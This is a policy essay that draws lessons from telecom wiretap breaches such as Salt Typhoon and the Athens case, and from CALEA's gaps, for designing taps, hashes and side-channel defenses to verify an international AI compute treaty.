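Salt Typhoon is a hacking group that US officials attribute to the Chinese state. Orion Policy Institute's *APT Profile* (2026) links it to China's Ministry of State Security. According to the FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), the group infiltrated at least eight US communications companies in a campaign that became public in September 2024. US agencies later raised the count to at least 200 American organizations, with victims in 80 countries, according to a letter to the FCC's chairman from Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025).

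The first account of access to wiretap systems came from the Wall Street Journal, which reported in October 2024 that the intruders may have had access, perhaps for months or longer, to information in the systems the government uses for court-authorized wiretap requests. *CALEA Was a National Security Disaster Waiting to Happen* (Landau, 2024) points out that the article concerned the requests and did not indicate that the intruders had obtained the intercepted communications.

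According to Cantwell, the FBI confirmed part of the story in April 2025, when it said that the intruders had "accessed and copied select information on wiretap systems" used by US law enforcement. It remains unclear what they copied or how they reached it. Cantwell also cites US officials who said that the intruders could locate millions of people and "record phone calls at will", but she does not connect these abilities to the wiretap systems. Intruders with enough control over a carrier's network might be able to do both without using those systems.

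Schneier (2024), in *China Possibly Hacking US “Lawful Access” Backdoor*, inferred from the Journal's wording that the intruders had entered through one of the companies that handle wiretap requests between the police and carriers. Landau also considered this possible. But in a 2025 joint advisory, American and allied agencies said the intruders focused on the routers of major telecom providers and moved from there into other networks. That makes entry through a request-handling company a less likely explanation for the campaign as a whole, though the intruders could still have used one to reach the wiretap information.

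Even a list of wiretap requests would be valuable to China. Landau, a cybersecurity professor at Tufts University, explains that it would reveal which of China's agents the United States had discovered. She recalls a 2013 Washington Post report that Chinese hackers who had broken into Google several years earlier had reached a database of US surveillance targets.

Whether the intruders have left the carriers' networks is disputed. Cantwell asked AT&T and Verizon in June 2025 for documents showing that they had fixed the problem, and had received none by November. The carriers' associations said their members had strengthened their networks, but the FCC acknowledged the same month that attackers were still exploiting some of the weaknesses. In August 2026 a bipartisan House report found that three Chinese state carriers had kept equipment and network links in the United States, and tied these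 to Salt Typhoon (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese carriers never left US networks, House report says*). Chinese experts replied that the claims had no factual basis (Chen, 2026, *US Congress ‘Salt Typhoon’ report politicizes cybersecurity, lacks technical evidence*).

The authority that receives intercepted data can also be a target. In February 2026 the FBI began investigating unusual activity in one of its systems, which stores records of whom surveillance targets communicate with. Nextgov's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026) describes a notice to Congress about the breach. The FBI classified the breach as a "major incident", according to Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026). The FBI did not name the intruder, and the suspicion of China came from press reports, as CPO Magazine notes. The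 breach may have been unrelated to Salt Typhoon.

### The FCC's ruling and its withdrawal

On January 15, 2025, five days before the change of administration, the FCC ruled that section 105 of CALEA requires carriers to secure their networks against unlawful interception. Under that section, carriers must "ensure" that interceptions on their switching premises take place "only" with authorization. The FCC reasoned that carriers must therefore prevent all other interceptions, including those by foreign spies.

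The FCC thought a carrier was unlikely to meet this duty without basic measures such as changing default passwords and asking users for a second proof of identity. Failing to fix known flaws would probably also violate it. The FCC called for these measures across the whole company, because an intruder can enter through an office computer and move from there to the surveillance systems. It also proposed separate rules that would have required cybersecurity plans from many other companies, including broadcasters and satellite operators.

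Three industry associations asked the FCC to reconsider, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center opposed the request. On November 20, 2025, the FCC voted two to one to withdraw both the ruling and the proposed rules, with Chairman Carr and Commissioner Trusty in favor and Commissioner Gomez against (FCC, 2025).

The majority made three main legal arguments. The first was that the FCC can enforce CALEA only through rules it has adopted, and that only courts can enforce the statute directly. The second was that Section 105 covers interception on a carrier's "switching premises", not its whole network. The third was that courts have read "interception" to mean acquiring a communication in transit, whereas measures such as stronger passwords also protect stored data.

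The majority also thought the ruling was ineffective because the duty was too vague for carriers to know which weaknesses to fix first. It preferred voluntary cooperation, and carriers had by then agreed to fix outdated equipment faster, review who had access to their systems and share more information about attacks.

Cantwell objected that the FCC was removing a legal duty without replacing it, after lobbying by the companies that the hackers had breached. She argued that those companies had failed to detect the intruders and had given her no evidence of removing them.

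The majority's legal case is stronger than its practical one. The statute contains the words "switching premises", and an intruder may do much of the damage outside those premises. But the FCC's order attributes the Salt Typhoon attacks to publicly known flaws and "other avoidable weaknesses", which basic measures like those in the withdrawn ruling are meant to remove.

A treaty should state its security duties explicitly instead of leaving them to be inferred later from a clause about authorization. It should also specify who is responsible for a flaw that a manufacturer left in the tap, a question that Vodafone and its regulator disputed after the break-in.

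### Mandated access as a vulnerability

Landau argues that adding a wiretap function to a switch designs a security breach into it. She thinks several changes since 1994 have probably made this breach easier to exploit, though the lack of public technical detail makes it hard to be certain. Carriers can now deliver intercepted material over the internet instead of leased lines. Automation has replaced employees an attacker would have had to deceive or recruit. Carriers store wiretap orders more centrally, and some use intermediary companies to deliver the material.

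Matt Blaze, a computer scientist, made a similar argument to a House committee in April 2025. The Washington Times (2025) reports his view that wiretaps used to involve a human but no longer do. *Arguing Against CALEA* (Schneier, 2025) quotes Blaze's argument that CALEA's requirements have changed little in three decades while the networks have changed radically, so that "something like Salt Typhoon was inevitable". Schneier himself objects that an access function can't distinguish a lawful user from an intruder.

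Authentication is supposed to make that distinction, but Landau reports that the revised industry standard for CALEA switches did not require authentication for access to intercepted calls or call data. In 2010, IBM researcher Tom Cross found that Cisco's published interception architecture allowed unauthorized people to intercept communications. His work supports the IETF's case for publishing interception designs so that others can find the flaws.

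Dickie George, a former technical director at the NSA, told Landau that the agency had found security problems in every CALEA-compliant switch that manufacturers submitted for use by the Defense Department. This account is secondhand, and it omits how serious the problems were and whether similar switches without interception functions had fewer.

Landau also worried about the incentives. She, Blaze and Steve Bellovin, another computer scientist, had argued that internet telephone companies would spend little on securing wiretap software because their business did not depend on it. They also expected that few friendly experts would examine the software, and that criminals or spies who found a flaw would keep it secret. When Landau met FCC staff in 2011, she found that they had never considered requiring security tests of the switches.

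One reply is that both intrusions exploited ordinary weaknesses. On the public evidence, neither group got in through mandated access. Salt Typhoon used known flaws that the carriers could have fixed. In Athens, the intruders controlled the switches before they used the copying function, and Vodafone kept poor logs. With that much control, they could probably have copied calls without a built-in function, although they would have had to write more software.

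Built-in access did help the intruders once they were inside. In Athens, they found a ready-made function that copies calls without disturbing them, and Salt Typhoon copied information from systems that exist to conduct wiretaps. Police would have kept records of their targets even without CALEA, but not necessarily in systems that someone could reach from abroad. The evidence that built-in access makes a break-in more damaging is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes one inevitable.

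If so, better safeguards could reduce the damage. Spinellis notes that Blaze and Bellovin both saw the Athens case as a warning about interception interfaces, and that Bellovin also stressed logging and procedure. Landau criticizes CALEA, but she would require hardware keys for logging in, two people to approve access, and as much separation as possible between the software that controls interception and everything else. She would also have engineers try to break into the systems before carriers start using them and regularly afterwards.

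These measures cost money, and some experts doubt that they are enough. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, told Lawfare's podcast that the CALEA breach was a reminder of the worst case. He had also become more confident in an alternative, which is to let police hack suspects' devices under legal authority.

### Taps that deliver readable traffic

A treaty tap that delivered readable traffic would expose far more than a wiretap on one person, because the Verifier would receive model weights and customers' conversations by design. A third state could steal this data from the tap or the Verifier's archive without breaking into the Prover's own systems or opening its own data centers to monitoring in return.

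The hash-and-challenge protocol greatly reduces this risk by giving the Verifier only fingerprints of the traffic. But readable data still exists elsewhere, including in one place that the protocol creates.

| Where an intruder gets in | If the tap delivers readable traffic | If the tap delivers only hashes |
|---|---|---|
| The tap | All traffic that passes through | The same traffic, but with no easy way to send it out |
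| The Verifier's archive | Everything delivered so far | Hashes, and the timing and volume of traffic |
| The Prover's archive | Whatever the Prover keeps for its own use | All requests and answers that the treaty requires it to keep |
| The protected facility | Not needed if the Verifier reads the traffic itself | The originals under challenge, and the declared model |

The Prover's archive could become a serious liability. An operator might otherwise delete its customers' conversations after a few weeks, but random challenges would require it to keep them all for as long as the treaty specified. The Prover could encrypt the archive and keep most of it offline, since it needs only a few records at a time.

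On the compute fabric, the tap itself may have to store samples of readable data. Most of the samples would be gradients and activations, but a thief might learn a lot from them about how the Prover trains its models. The tap could encrypt each sample so only the protected facility could read it.

The Athens case is a good reason to build taps that can't deliver content. A device that could send either hashes or full packets, with full packets switched off, would put the Prover in Vodafone's position of owning a copying function that it had never agreed to use and that someone else might activate. A tap that sends only hashes needs just a slow output connection and enough memory for a short buffer, and these physical limits are easier to inspect than a software setting.

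### Logs for both sides and one-way outputs

In Cankaya and colleagues' design, the Prover and the Verifier both receive every hash, so each has a list that does not depend on the other's computers. Comparing the two lists provides the check that was missing in Athens. An intruder who wanted to change the record secretly would have to break into both archives. The two sides should compare their lists often, because a difference found after a year would be hard to explain.

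The comparison also has to cover the tap itself. If an intruder altered the tap before it computed the hashes, both sides would receive the same false hashes and their lists would match. The Prover could detect this by recomputing the hashes, but it would have no reason to report the false hashes if they hid its own undeclared work. This is another reason for the Verifier to run its own tests with known packets.

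The same problem arises with flaws in the design. A Prover would promptly report a flaw that exposed its models, but not one that let it hide traffic. Telecom experts had a similar worry about criminals who discover flaws in wiretap software. Under a treaty, the Verifier would at least have a strong interest in finding the flaws that let the Prover hide traffic, and open designs would let outsiders search for both kinds.

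One-way outputs, such as those of the Secure Gateway Device, also protect the Prover because they let hashes leave but carry no instructions back. An intruder in the Verifier's network could not use that connection to reprogram the tap or reach the data center.

However, a tap that accepts no remote instructions can't receive remote security updates either, and Salt Typhoon exploited known flaws that carriers had not fixed. Technicians from both sides would have to install each update on site. The Athens intruders took advantage of a feature that let Ericsson's switches accept new software while running, so that updates would not cut off calls. A treaty tap could require a restart and both sides' approval for any change, with a spare device to carry the traffic in the meantime.

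### False evidence, disruption and the protected facility

Hashes protect secrets better than they protect the treaty's evidence. If a third state broke into the Prover's archive and altered a small share of the stored answers, those answers would no longer match their hashes. Random challenges would probably select one eventually, and an honest Prover would appear to have cheated. The Prover could guard against this by keeping a second copy offline and regularly checking its archive against the hashes.

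A dishonest Prover might instead break into the Verifier's archive and replace the hashes that would expose it. The Verifier could keep several copies on media that nobody can overwrite, since grouped hashes take up relatively little space.

If someone tampered with the evidence, the parties might not find out who did it in time. Greek authorities took ten years to name a suspect in the Athens case, and Chinese experts still dispute American claims about Salt Typhoon. A state that wanted the treaty to fail would only have to make each party suspect the other. The parties could agree to treat a single failed challenge or a mismatch between their logs as a reason for a joint investigation rather than proof of a violation.

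An intruder might also stop the taps, which would cut the data center off from its customers if links had to shut down whenever recording stopped. A short grace period would reduce the damage, but a Prover could stage an attack on itself to use the links unmonitored during that period. The parties could cap each site's total unrecorded time per year, whatever the cause.

The protected facility would probably be the most valuable target, because it would hold readable copies of the data that the Verifier sees only as hashes, along with a working copy of the declared model. If one facility served many data centers, a single break-in could expose several companies' models, much as a breach of centralized wiretap records can expose many investigations.

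Landau's safeguards would be a reasonable start for the facility's design, with one person from each side needed to open it. The facility could also have no outside network connection, erase the data after each check and release only whether the records passed. That result would need protection too, because an intruder could falsify it without altering any records. Before the facility received any real models, specialists from both states could try to steal a dummy model from it and falsify its results.

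## Traffic that interception does not reach

An interception system can also miss traffic when it works as designed and nobody has attacked it. Customers may encrypt their messages, switch to a service that the law does not cover, or communicate over a path with no capture point. AI clusters have a counterpart to each of these gaps.

### Encryption and the carrier's exemption

Under section 103(b)(3) of the U.S. law CALEA, carriers don't have to decrypt a customer's communications unless they provided the encryption and have the information needed to undo it. A mobile carrier that encrypts calls on its radio link must therefore hand them over in readable form. But if an app encrypts a message before it leaves the phone, the carrier only has to deliver the encrypted packets.

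Encryption rarely blocked wiretaps from 2001 to 2014. The Mercatus Center (2016), a research center at George Mason University, counted 32,539 wiretap orders in that period. Police encountered encryption in 147 of them and could not decipher it in 15.

Judges authorized 1,735 wiretaps in 2025, according to U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*, the latest annual count. Police encountered encryption in 525 of these, or 30 percent, and could not decipher the messages in 486. The table combines federal and state wiretaps. Its figures for 2020 come from Zuckerman Spaeder, a law firm, and those for 2023 from an earlier U.S. Courts report.

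| Year | Wiretaps that met encryption | Not deciphered |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 13 | At least 4 |
| 2020 | 398 | 383 |
| 2023 | 472 | 425 |
| 2024 | 608 | 533 |
| 2025 | 525 | 486 |

The number of wiretaps in which police encountered encryption fell in 2025 only because there were fewer wiretaps. The share rose from about 26 percent in 2024, according to U.S. Courts figures, to 30 percent in 2025. The true share for 2025 may be higher, because prosecutors sent no usable report on 329 of the wiretaps, and probably nobody counted encryption in those. Excluding them, the share would be 37 percent.

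These figures show that police now often receive traffic they can't read, but not whether encryption hid a few messages or all of them, or whether police solved the case anyway. They also leave out foreign intelligence surveillance and wiretaps that police decided not to request.

### The "going dark" debate

Officials say they are "going dark" when a court lets them intercept communications but technology stops them from reading the contents. In 2015 the FBI's Amy Hess objected to critics who cited the low numbers in the wiretap reports. She said agents who expect a suspect to use an encrypted device are "not going to pursue it", according to The Intercept's *FBI Keeps Telling Purely Theoretical Encryption Horror Stories* (2015). A Justice Department lawyer who appeared with her could not say how often encryption obstructed investigations.

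The critics thought the next report proved them right. The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* (2016) noted that investigators encountered encryption less often in 2015, even though state courts authorized more wiretaps. The argument was reasonable when encryption appeared in 13 of 4,148 wiretaps, but it no longer holds a decade later.

Hess's claim about wiretaps that agents never request is harder to test. The annual number of authorized wiretaps fell by 58 percent between 2015 and 2025, and nearly all of the decline was in cases where drugs were the most serious offense. That would fit drug dealers moving to encrypted apps. But the number also depends on the agencies' workload. The Drug Enforcement Administration reported 741 fewer wiretaps in 2025 than in 2024, more than the net decline that year. It attributed the drop to having cleared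 a backlog in 2024.

Investigations can still succeed when some intercepted traffic is unreadable. Arrests from wiretaps rose 3 percent in 2025, to 5,633, although one Florida judicial circuit accounted for 869 of them.

The critics' better argument is that an intruder could steal the keys a company keeps for answering court orders, a security risk that Salt Typhoon has made easier to imagine. Congress has left CALEA's exemption in place since 1994, and American politicians objected when Britain tried to get around encryption. Members of both parties wrote to Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, to oppose secret proceedings over a demand to Apple.

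The demand concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the keys to a user's iCloud data on the user's own devices, so Apple can't read the data even under a lawful order. In November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the government had served Apple with a technical capability notice, which officials had refused to confirm for almost two years. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports that the judges have not yet decided whether the notice is lawful. They will hear that question in the first half of 2027.

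Apple stopped offering the feature to new British users in February 2025. It now holds the keys to their backups, photos and notes, though iMessage and FaceTime remain end-to-end encrypted. According to IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order*, the government withdrew a demand that would have reached users abroad, after Washington objected, and then reportedly issued one limited to British users.

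The government argues that a judge can already authorize a search of a criminal's home or car, and that online data should be no different. Liberty (2026), a civil liberties group that has brought its own case, warns that such notices can expose bank details, health records and private conversations. Britain passed the law behind the notice in 2016, so a ruling on this use of it will have taken more than ten years.

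The current dispute in the EU is about scanning private messages, which supporters defend as a way to protect children. In June 2026, member states moved to revive a temporary scanning regime, a step that could backfire, according to Euronews' *EU countries consider risky move to revive message-scanning regime* (2026). Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reports that the EU extended the regime a month later. Scanning looks for certain material across many people's messages, so it does not restore police's ability to follow one suspect's conversations.

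### Who holds the keys in a data center

Police can't ask the target of a wiretap for encryption keys without revealing the wiretap, but a Verifier can ask the Prover, who already knows about the tap and usually holds the keys. As in the hash-and-challenge protocol, the Prover can save the keys and disclose them later, when they no longer protect any live connection.

Encryption is less common inside AI clusters than on telephones. In April 2026 Cankaya wrote that most frontier computing still ran on unencrypted internal networks. Google, Amazon and AMD did not encrypt the links between their accelerators. NVIDIA was the exception, and it planned to extend encryption across its processors and the links between them.

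NVIDIA's plans pose a difficulty because of the trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a chip that hides data and keys even from the machine's owner. Cloud companies offer TEEs to customers who don't want to trust the operator. If the keys exist only inside the TEE and the chip erases them after each session, neither the Prover nor NVIDIA can recover them. Cankaya expected that no NVIDIA chips before the Rubin generation could encrypt fast links this way without losing much speed, so a treaty signed soon would mostly cover hardware without this problem.

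CALEA's rule would be a bad model for hardware that does encrypt its traffic. A carrier without the key has no duty to decrypt, so under the same rule a Prover could escape its obligations by buying chips that hide the keys. The British approach fits better because it obliges a company to retain the ability to read the data. A treaty could require the Prover to keep the keys for as long as it keeps the traffic, and treat a missing key like a missing record.

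On links where a TEE makes this impossible, Cankaya suggests that the Prover could send the traffic unencrypted. The checks could instead run inside the TEE, but the Verifier would then have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which may be a company from the rival state. An active tap between the two ends could also decrypt the traffic as it passes, but this would add complexity and some delay.

Leaving the traffic unencrypted would remove a protection that some customers pay for. Cankaya replies that taps at the edge of the data center would offer a substitute, because they would expose an operator that sent customers' data out of the building. The substitute is only partial, because the operator's staff could still read the data inside the building, which a TEE is also meant to prevent.

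### Services outside the mandate

CALEA exempts information services, including "electronic messaging services," which it defines as software for sharing "data, images, sound, writing, or other information" among the users' own devices. This definition fits today's messaging apps almost perfectly, though its drafters can't have had them in mind in 1994.

The FCC took eleven years to extend CALEA to broadband and internet telephony, and messaging is still exempt. Police can have a broadband carrier copy a suspect's packets, including those from a messaging app, but the carrier doesn't have the keys to decrypt the app's messages. The app's operator may be able to help, but CALEA doesn't require it to build a way to intercept them.

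Other legislators have tried to cover such companies directly, with Britain's 2016 act and Canada's Bill C-22. Both came long after people started sending messages over the internet.

In treaty verification, the closest equivalent is computing that moves to an undeclared data center. This is a harder problem than messaging apps because the Verifier may not know the data center exists, even if the law covers it. A new app has to attract users, so police soon hear of it, and the only question is whether the law applies.

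Baker and colleagues would look for such sites by tracking chips from the factory onwards, but this would have to be very accurate. Cankaya cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world's AI chips had the computing power of about 15 million H100s, an NVIDIA chip from 2022, and would reach about 100 million by 2027. A hidden site equal to 100,000 H100s would be 0.7 percent of the 15 million and 0.1 percent of the 100 million. Ordinary inventory errors could easily be that large, so the Verifier would also need evidence from other sources, such as intelligence reports and whistleblowers.

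### Direct calls and internal traffic

A tap in the wrong place misses traffic even when the law covers the service. For example, taps on home telephone lines missed forwarded calls.

Internet calls can cause the same problem. A calling service may use its servers only to help two users find each other, after which the sound travels directly between them. A tap at the service's servers would record that the call took place but not what the callers said. The sound still crosses each user's internet connection, so a tap there can copy it. The FCC's 2005 decision required broadband providers to be ready for such taps.

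CALEA exempts private networks and equipment whose sole purpose is to connect carriers to each other. The second exemption does little harm, because the carriers at both ends have their own capture points.

Standards bodies have had mixed success in filling such gaps. The conference-call features on the punch list took until 2002. 3GPP's rule about testing interception in advance is meant to prevent this kind of delay.

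The lesson from telephone networks is to move the capture point closer to the target. In an AI cluster, the target is the chips, and tapping gets harder closer to them. Cankaya thinks the lowest practical place to tap most clusters is between the two layers of switches that connect the servers in a group of racks. The links below that are short fibers with little light to spare for a tap and, in many of the newest systems, copper.

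Splitters don't work on copper, and the alternatives depend on chip makers. At the newest speeds, a signal sent over copper may arrive with as little as 1/30,000 of its original power, and Cankaya expects taps on copper to be costly and complex at best. The groups of GPUs connected by copper are also growing, and Cankaya expects NVIDIA's racks to go from 72 GPUs to 576.

The same problem arises in Google's pods of more than 9,000 accelerators, where Cankaya warns that a whole frontier training run could finish without crossing a tap on the outer network. Cankaya also thinks a single 576-GPU rack could train a model at today's frontier. This is more plausible for a Google pod, which has about sixteen times as many chips, but in both cases the trend is toward training that the taps would miss.

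The Verifier would still have some evidence without these taps. A training run needs data and instructions, and its results have to go somewhere, so Cankaya would rely more on taps at the edge of the data center and on the storage fabric as the racks grow. Power meters could also show that a pod had been busy for weeks when its declared work should have taken days. But the Verifier could no longer sample the calculation itself and compare it with the declared one.

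Even where splitters work, many links would go without taps for years. Cankaya's plan needs one optical switch for every 256 GPUs, or about 390,000 switches for the GPUs expected to exist by 2027. Manufacturers made about 10,000 switches in 2023, and forecasters expected more than 50,000 a year by 2029. At that rate, the plan would take nearly eight years of world output, although Cankaya believes production could grow if there were demand.

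A treaty could instead accept that some groups of chips will communicate unobserved and put a boundary around each group. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) takes this approach. A group used only to answer users' questions can work with a connection of a few gigabits per second to the rest of the building, which is cheap to monitor. Smaller groups put less computing power inside each boundary but cost more to enclose.

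### Hidden signals

Such a boundary is useful only if nothing else crosses it. Both wiretaps and treaty taps can record a link perfectly and still miss a message hidden in ordinary traffic or sent by another physical route. Cankaya and colleagues' gateway device is meant to limit hidden messages, and MIRI's design deals mainly with other physical routes.

MIRI's design would tolerate leaks of a few kilobits per second, which makes the defenses much cheaper. At 5 kilobits per second, copying a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take more than three years. That rate would also be too slow for ordinary large-scale training across several sites. Short messages could still get through, so the design suits agreements under which small violations are acceptable.

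The defenses rely on a limit from information theory. The most information that a channel can carry, *C*, depends on the width of its frequency band, *B*, and on the ratio of signal power *S* to noise power *N*:

*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*).

A defender can lower a channel's capacity, *C*, by weakening the signal or adding noise. For example, holding *C* to 1 percent of the bandwidth, *B*, requires signal power below about 0.7 percent of the noise power. Holding a one-gigahertz band to one kilobit per second requires signal power below a millionth of the noise power.

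MIRI combines four kinds of defense to get there:

- Inspectors look for hardware that has no legitimate reason to be in a server, with X-rays or by taking some machines apart.
- Metal enclosures, filters on power cables and physical gaps between racks weaken any signal that tries to leave.
- The Verifier produces noise that the Prover can't predict.
- Sensors listen for signals that should not be there, which forces anyone sending them to use very little power.

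The Verifier can subtract the noise from its own sensors' readings because it knows what it is transmitting. Ordinary radios have already reduced such noise by a factor of about 8,000. For optical links, equipment under the Verifier's control could convert the light to an electrical signal and back at the boundary, so that no light from the Prover's machines leaves the enclosure. A pod that answers questions would need only a handful of converters, while a pod used in training would need hundreds, costing a few percent as much as the servers.

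All of this equipment needs protection from the Prover, so MIRI also assumes guards, cameras and unannounced inspections. The parts for eight racks worth $32 million would cost about $35,000 to $150,000, or 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the racks' value. This estimate excludes the guards and inspectors, and the price of the power filters is uncertain because manufacturers mostly make them to order.

Destructive inspections would also be expensive, since taking ten racks apart could destroy $40 million of hardware. If one rack in ten contained something hidden, and teardowns always found it, inspecting a sample of ten would have a 65 percent chance of finding at least one such rack. If the share were one in a hundred, the chance would be about 10 percent. MIRI is unsure whether inspectors or a determined state would have the advantage, but expects that the risk of being caught even once would deter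 many attempts.

The design comes from a three-week study of the literature. MIRI thinks states would want to build a prototype and have specialists attack it before relying on it. States would also have to limit how much hidden data the models' answers can carry, which Cankaya and colleagues estimate at up to 40 megabits per second for a large data center. That is 8,000 times the 5 kilobits in MIRI's example, so the enclosures and filters would add little security until operators could reproduce their models' output exactly.
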